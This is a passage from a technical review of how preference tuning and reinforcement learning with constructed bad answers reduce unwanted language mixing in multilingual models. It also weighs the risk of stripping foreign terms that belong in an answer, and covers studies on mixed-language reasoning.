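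One bad answer makes a large difference to a group. If seven answers earn a reward of 1 and the eighth earns 0, the GRPO formula gives each good answer an advantage of about 0.4 and the bad one about −2.6. If the eighth answer also earned 1, all the advantages would be zero. When the steering works, nearly every group contains a failure that ordinary training almost never encounters.

The researchers tested three Qwen3 models, the largest with 30 billion parameters, on about 10,000 prompts kept out of training. With steered answers, endless repetition fell sharply early in training and kept falling to a very low level. Ordinary reinforcement learning reduced it only modestly.

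Scores on a multilingual mathematics test rose by 2.3 to 5.8 points, compared with changes of −0.3 to 1.1 points after ordinary reinforcement learning. Some of the extra correct answers may have come from solutions that would otherwise have ended in a loop. But the two larger models scored 1.0 to 1.5 points lower on following instructions than they did after ordinary reinforcement learning.

### Does it matter if the bad answer is clumsy?

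Steering can make text less fluent, which *Qwen-Scope* calls "inconsequential" in a rejected answer. The results on repetition are compatible with this claim, since general ability didn't decline across the board, but they are an easy test of it. Endless repetition is itself not fluent, so a model that learned only to avoid clumsy text would also learn to avoid loops. Such a model could still write a stray Chinese word, because the rest of the answer is usually fluent.

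Yang and colleagues' experiments with math problems show that how a bad answer is made can matter a great deal. They trained two Qwen3 models on problems the models already solved every time, and added two wrong solutions to each group of eight. They made these solutions in three ways. The table gives the average score on eight tests of mathematics, reasoning and instruction following.

| Wrong solutions in the group | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion parameters |
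|---|---|---|
| None added (ordinary GRPO) | 28.9 | 38.7 |
| Correct solution with only the final answer changed | 27.7 | 33.4 |
| Start of a solution, continued towards a given wrong answer | 30.3 | 37.3 |
| Whole solution that the model wrote when told to be wrong | 31.5 | 41.2 |

All three methods give the groups unequal rewards, so the model has something to learn from. But changing only the final answer worked worse than adding no wrong solutions. In the larger model, it reduced the score on a set of competition problems from 27.4% to 4.0%.

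A correct solution with its final answer changed resembles a Korean answer with an injected English word, because almost everything in it is right. If two of the eight solutions in a group are bad, GRPO gives each bad one an advantage of −1.7 and each good one +0.6. So even if the undamaged original is also in the group, training lowers the probability of the correct steps the two share about three times as strongly as it raises it. Token-injected answers would probably do similar damage in GRPO. DPO is safer in this respect because the chosen and rejected answers are identical before the first foreign word, so the increase for one and the decrease for the other cancel out there.

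These experiments don't test fluency directly, because a solution with a changed answer reads well up to its last line. But they count against the broader idea that any bad text will serve as a negative example. The best results came from wrong solutions that the model wrote from start to finish, even though it made the mistakes only on request.

The equivalent for language would be to tell a model to include some Chinese words in an Arabic answer, then delete the instruction from the training example. But a model following that instruction might mix languages as a bilingual speaker would, rather than as it does by accident. Steering could come closer to the real error. The Chinese feature already becomes more active before a natural slip, so weak steering might cause slips at points where the model was already close to making one. Strong steering would be more likely to turn the whole answer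 into Chinese. To find the right strength, a developer could check how probable the first Chinese token was without steering, and keep only the answers in which the model might have written it unaided.

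## Can this training remove foreign words that belong in an answer?

In principle it can, though no study seems to have checked. If foreign words appear only in the rejected responses, a model can fit the training pairs by never writing in another script. It would then lose foreign names, technical terms and quotations, and might refuse to translate. The closest evidence comes from experiments that treated all English as an error and from work on models that reason in more than one language.

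### Foreign words that a reader wants

Zhang and colleagues list cases where an answer needs a second language. Names such as Python and iPhone appear in computing text in any language, a user may ask in Chinese for program code, and a learner may want a foreign phrase explained.

Lee and colleagues print a sample answer that shows how common such words are in Korean. The answer, which explains types of invention in patent law, repeats each Korean term in Chinese characters, as in 개량 발명(改良發明), "improvement invention". Korean writers do this to make clear which of several similar-sounding words they mean. The answer also uses the abbreviation "R&D" and the English word "paradigm". It reads well, but its LPR is only 0.67, so it fails the 0.9 cutoff. In the battery answer from the same set, the English in "플러스 극(positive terminal)" helps a reader who wants to look the term up, but "starting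 point" in the middle of a Korean sentence is a slip, and a rule based on script can't tell the two apart.

The training data contain no examples of foreign words that belong in an answer, because the filter kept only chosen responses written entirely in Korean. It would also have removed requests to translate something into English, since a correct answer would contain English.

At a temperature of 1.0, SmolLM2 had an average WPR of 1.0000 after ORPO, so practically every token that the measure counts was Korean. If any of the 1,000 test prompts called for an abbreviation or a term in brackets, the model must have left it out or spelled it in Korean letters. The score was also 1.0000 after SFT, which used no rejected responses, so filtering the chosen responses may be enough on its own to remove wanted foreign words.

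Training a model to suppress some foreign words can also make it suppress others that weren't in the training data. This happened when Choo and colleagues trained on only a few candidate tokens at a time. The wider suppression is useful where a foreign word would be an error, but the researchers didn't test places where one belongs.

Zhang and colleagues came closest to measuring the risk for constructed rejections. They trained an ORPO baseline on synthetic rejected responses, but reported only its stray characters and task performance. They also checked whether their Language Confusion Gate still allowed English in translations where it belongs. The same check on the ORPO model would have given a first answer, although no single rate of English use is correct. Claude Sonnet 4, a strong model of 2025, used Latin letters in only 23.3% of its translations of these sentences, far less often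 than the reference translations did. A person would have to judge which of the missing words the reader needed.

### Counting all English as an error

Choo and colleagues repeated their comparison of training methods under a stricter rule, in which English counted as a wrong language. The rejected responses for DPO and ORPO were the models' own. The rule still resembles the one implied by token injection, because an English word makes a response count as bad even when the word is useful.

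The table shows averages over four models and four languages. The last two columns compare accuracy with the earlier setting, in which English was neutral. They are calculated from the published scores, separately for the three tests that models had to answer in the target language and the seven they had to answer in English.

| Training | RPR | Accuracy | Change, target-language tests | Change, English tests |
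|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 58.2% | 0.0 | −0.1 |
| SFT | 47.2% | 50.7% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DPO | 72.7% | 54.6% | −3.8 | −0.3 |
| ORPO | 69.8% | 54.6% | −1.4 | −0.1 |
| TLPO | 77.6% | 56.2% | −2.1 | −1.8 |

Every method lowered accuracy. Choo and colleagues argue that suppressing English during training distorts the model's knowledge. They describe English as a primary language for reasoning and knowledge, and argue that models often use an English word because it is more precise.

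The results for DPO fit this explanation well. The stricter rule hardly affected its scores on English tests but lowered them by almost four points on tests in the target language, where the model had to do without English. The models wrote out their reasoning in all of these tests, so a ban on English words could affect the reasoning as well as the final answer. Scores for TLPO, the method that adjusts single tokens, fell about as much on the English tests, which suggests more general damage.

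The explanation can't account for SFT's loss of accuracy, because the SFT models used English in more responses after training than before. Their accuracy scores are identical under both rules, evidently because they come from the same models. Most of the drop in accuracy for DPO and ORPO also appeared when English was neutral (about 2.4 of 3.6 points for DPO and 3.2 of 3.6 for ORPO).

A single failure can noticeably change these averages. In the neutral setting, Qwen3-8B's collapse in Japanese alone lowered DPO's average by about two points. A similar collapse under the stricter rule could explain much of the difference between the two settings.

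Even the stricter rule allowed some English. The detector ignored units, function names, web addresses and words that begin with a capital letter, on the assumption that capitalized words are names. It therefore allowed "Python" but not "paradigm". Someone building corrupted answers could use a similar list of exceptions to decide which words never to inject.

Choo and colleagues also removed every training prompt that contained characters from outside the target language, to exclude translation requests. This removed between 1,110 and 4,338 of the 67,017 prompts for each language. Their consistency test left out instructions that ask for another language, and none of the ten accuracy tests measures translation, so a model could have become worse at translating without any effect on the published scores.

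### Answers that are wrong only for a particular prompt

Oh and colleagues' OLA benchmark tests whether models can work out which language a user expects when the prompt mixes two. For the simple part, GPT-4o inserted Korean phrases into English questions or English phrases into Korean ones, and the model should reply in the language that supplies the grammar. In the complex part, the instruction is in one language and the text it refers to is in the other. The model should summarize or explain the text in the language of the instruction, but edit or continue it in the text's own language.

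Six native speakers, three for each language, judged which language they would expect a reply in and how much the wrong one would bother them. The researchers kept prompts on which at least two people agreed. For more than 90% of the prompts, users would have rejected a reply in the wrong language or specified the language next time.

The five models mostly erred by avoiding English. In the simple part, when replies should have been in Korean, at least 97% were. When replies should have been in English, the rates were much lower, at 21.7% for Gemini 3 Pro, 24.4% for GPT-5.1 and 75.2% for Qwen 2.5, the best of the five. GPT-5.1 replied in English to only 8.8% of English questions with Chinese phrases in them. Different scripts can't be the whole explanation, because the same thing happened with Indonesian, which uses the Latin alphabet.

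Models seemed to rely on superficial cues: they were more likely to reply in Korean when more of the prompt's letters were Korean or when its last word was. Asking them to choose a language before answering didn't consistently help. Over 92% of replies were in the language the model had chosen, so wrong-language replies usually came from choosing the wrong language.

This bias is the opposite of the usual slip into English. A model with this bias already answers too many English questions in Korean, so training it only on Korean prompts with English rejected responses could make the bias worse.

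Oh and colleagues also found words from third languages, such as Russian or Japanese, in replies that were otherwise in the right language. When the reply should have been in Korean, the average rates across the five models were 5.4% at the level of whole sentences and 2.5% at the level of single characters. In one reply, part of the Korean word for "colonialism" was in Cyrillic letters. The researchers didn't count Chinese characters, because Korean text can use them legitimately.

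These intrusions were more frequent in models that had more training after pretraining. For Korean questions that include English phrases, the table gives the share of replies containing characters from a third language.

| Stage of training | OLMo | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| SFT | 1.9% | – |
| SFT and preference tuning | 7.8% | 2.0% |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable answers | 10.2% | 9.4% |

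In OLMo, adding DPO to SFT quadrupled the rate. Marchisio and colleagues also found more stray English words after preference tuning on English data. Longer replies could explain part of the increase, since they are more likely to contain a stray character, but the paper doesn't compare lengths.

Oh and colleagues gave OLMo 3.1, which had already been through DPO, another round with 1,079 pairs to correct its choice of language. The prompts mixed English and Korean, and their grammar could come from either language. In each pair, the chosen response was in the expected language and the rejected one was not. The model wrote both responses, and was told explicitly which language to use where necessary. The training used a version of DPO without the frozen reference model. With 64 pairs per update and one pass over the data, it took at most 17 updates.

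The table gives the percentage of replies in the expected language. The training pairs covered only the prompt types in the first two rows.

| Prompt | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| English question, Korean phrases | 57.4 | 66.3 |
| Korean question, English phrases | 99.3 | 99.6 |
| English instruction, Korean text | 47.9 | 43.8 |
| Korean instruction, English text | 77.8 | 84.0 |
| English question, Chinese phrases | 32.5 | 49.1 |
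| Chinese question, English phrases | 97.4 | 95.9 |

The largest gain was on English questions with Chinese phrases, although the training data had no such mixtures. The clearest loss, 4.1 points, was on English instructions about Korean text. With about 540 prompts of this kind, a difference of that size could be chance, but the training may also have taught the model to follow the language of the question when it should have kept to the language of the text. (The paper's text gives some different figures from its table. For English questions with Korean phrases it reports a rise from 54.3% to 62.1%, and for those with Chinese phrases a final score of 48.0%.)

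In these pairs, as in those for DictaLM 2.0, each language is right for some prompts and wrong for others, so the model has to use the prompt to choose the language. But an injected English word is wrong whatever the user asked, so a model can learn to avoid it without using the prompt.

OLA doesn't show whether this kind of training removes foreign words that belong in an answer, because it scores a reply by the language of most of its sentences and ignores single foreign terms by design. Oh and colleagues also don't report whether the extra round of DPO changed the rate of third-language intrusions.

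They do describe two kinds of error that could become more common if training suppresses foreign letters. Some Korean replies spelled English words awkwardly in Korean letters, such as 마인드풀니스 for "mindfulness", although Korean has its own word, 마음챙김. Others translated too literally, using 도전 과제 for a social-media "challenge", which Koreans call 챌린지. A model that avoids Latin letters would get a perfect score on every script-based measure even if it made these errors more often.

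Developers who build corrupted answers could borrow the idea of making a foreign word right in some pairs and wrong in others. They could keep chosen responses that contain names and technical terms, and leave those terms in place when they inject other words to make the rejected response. They could also add translation requests for which the English answer is the chosen response, or pairs in which the rejected response replaces a normal English term with an awkward Korean spelling. Nobody seems to have tested these pairs, but preference tuning can reward mixing. Nguyen and colleagues used code-mixed transcripts as chosen responses, and in their survey *Code-Mixing and Code-Switching for Text in the LLM Era*, Gupta, Jayarao and colleagues (2026) recommend training on preference scores to make mixed text more natural.

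### Mixing languages while reasoning

Many recent models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Some switch languages as they reason, which can help.

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning without first showing it examples of reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the model's output mixed languages and was hard to read. For its successor, R1, the company added a reward for keeping to one language. This made the reasoning more readable but caused "a slight degradation in the model's performance", according to a passage quoted in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026).

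Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, tested the effect directly on QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model from Alibaba. Given 500 mathematics problems in Chinese, the model switched languages in 77.4% of its answers. Many switches were to English technical terms. In one, it called division by zero "undefined", a single token in English that is less ambiguous than the usual Chinese words, one of which can also mean "pointless".

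When the researchers blocked all English words, forcing the model to reason in Chinese, accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points. But the same restriction improved accuracy on problems from the Chinese university entrance exam. Li and colleagues suggest that the model reasons better in Chinese on such problems but still tends to switch to English. They then trained a small network to predict whether each switch would help. Using its predictions to allow, block or force switches raised accuracy by 1.6 points on the first set of problems and 2.9 on the second, though the results varied a lot between test splits.

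Blocking words while a model writes is a harsher intervention than training. It forces the model to continue from a word it would not otherwise have produced, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that this alone may reduce accuracy.

Restricting a model's script also affects accuracy more in some languages than in others. In *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025) restricted the script three models used to reason about logic puzzles. For Arabic, Hindi and Japanese, accuracy was lowest when the models reasoned in the language's own script. Reasoning in Latin script instead raised accuracy on the Hindi puzzles by 44% to 115%. For English, French and Chinese, keeping to the language's own script made little difference.

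More recent work suggests that training can reduce the performance lost when models reason in the language of the prompt instead of English. *GRPO Beyond English* (Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning on nine models, rewarding them for reasoning either in English or in the language of the prompt. On languages seen in training, reasoning in English scored 1.3 to 4.1 points higher on average, depending on the model. The difference was larger for Bengali, Telugu and Swahili than for French, German, Chinese or Japanese. Earlier studies with little or no such training had found losses of ten points or more.

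The true loss may be larger for languages a model knows badly. Dobler and colleagues rewarded reasoning in the prompt's language only if the model already used that language in at least 2.5% of its reasoning. For several models, Chinese was the only non-English language that qualified. They also compared reasoning in English with reasoning in the prompt's language, so their results don't show what a model loses when it can no longer mix the two.

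*LANG* (2026) found a larger drop in performance from prompting than these averages show for training. Prompting a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to reason in the user's language raised language consistency from 23.3% to 85.1% on a mathematics test, but accuracy fell by 11.3%. The paper's method, which gives the model hints in several languages during reinforcement learning, kept the reasoning almost entirely in one language. Its combined score for consistency and accuracy on the same test was 24.1% higher than that of reinforcement learning that rewarded only consistency.

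None of these studies used corrupted answers, but their results support leaving the reasoning out of this training when only the final answer matters to the user. Wang, Lange and colleagues found that models mostly answer in the language of the prompt even after mixing languages in their reasoning. A developer could give both responses in a pair the same reasoning and corrupt only the answer. DPO would then have no direct effect on the reasoning, because the two responses would not differ until the first inserted foreign word.
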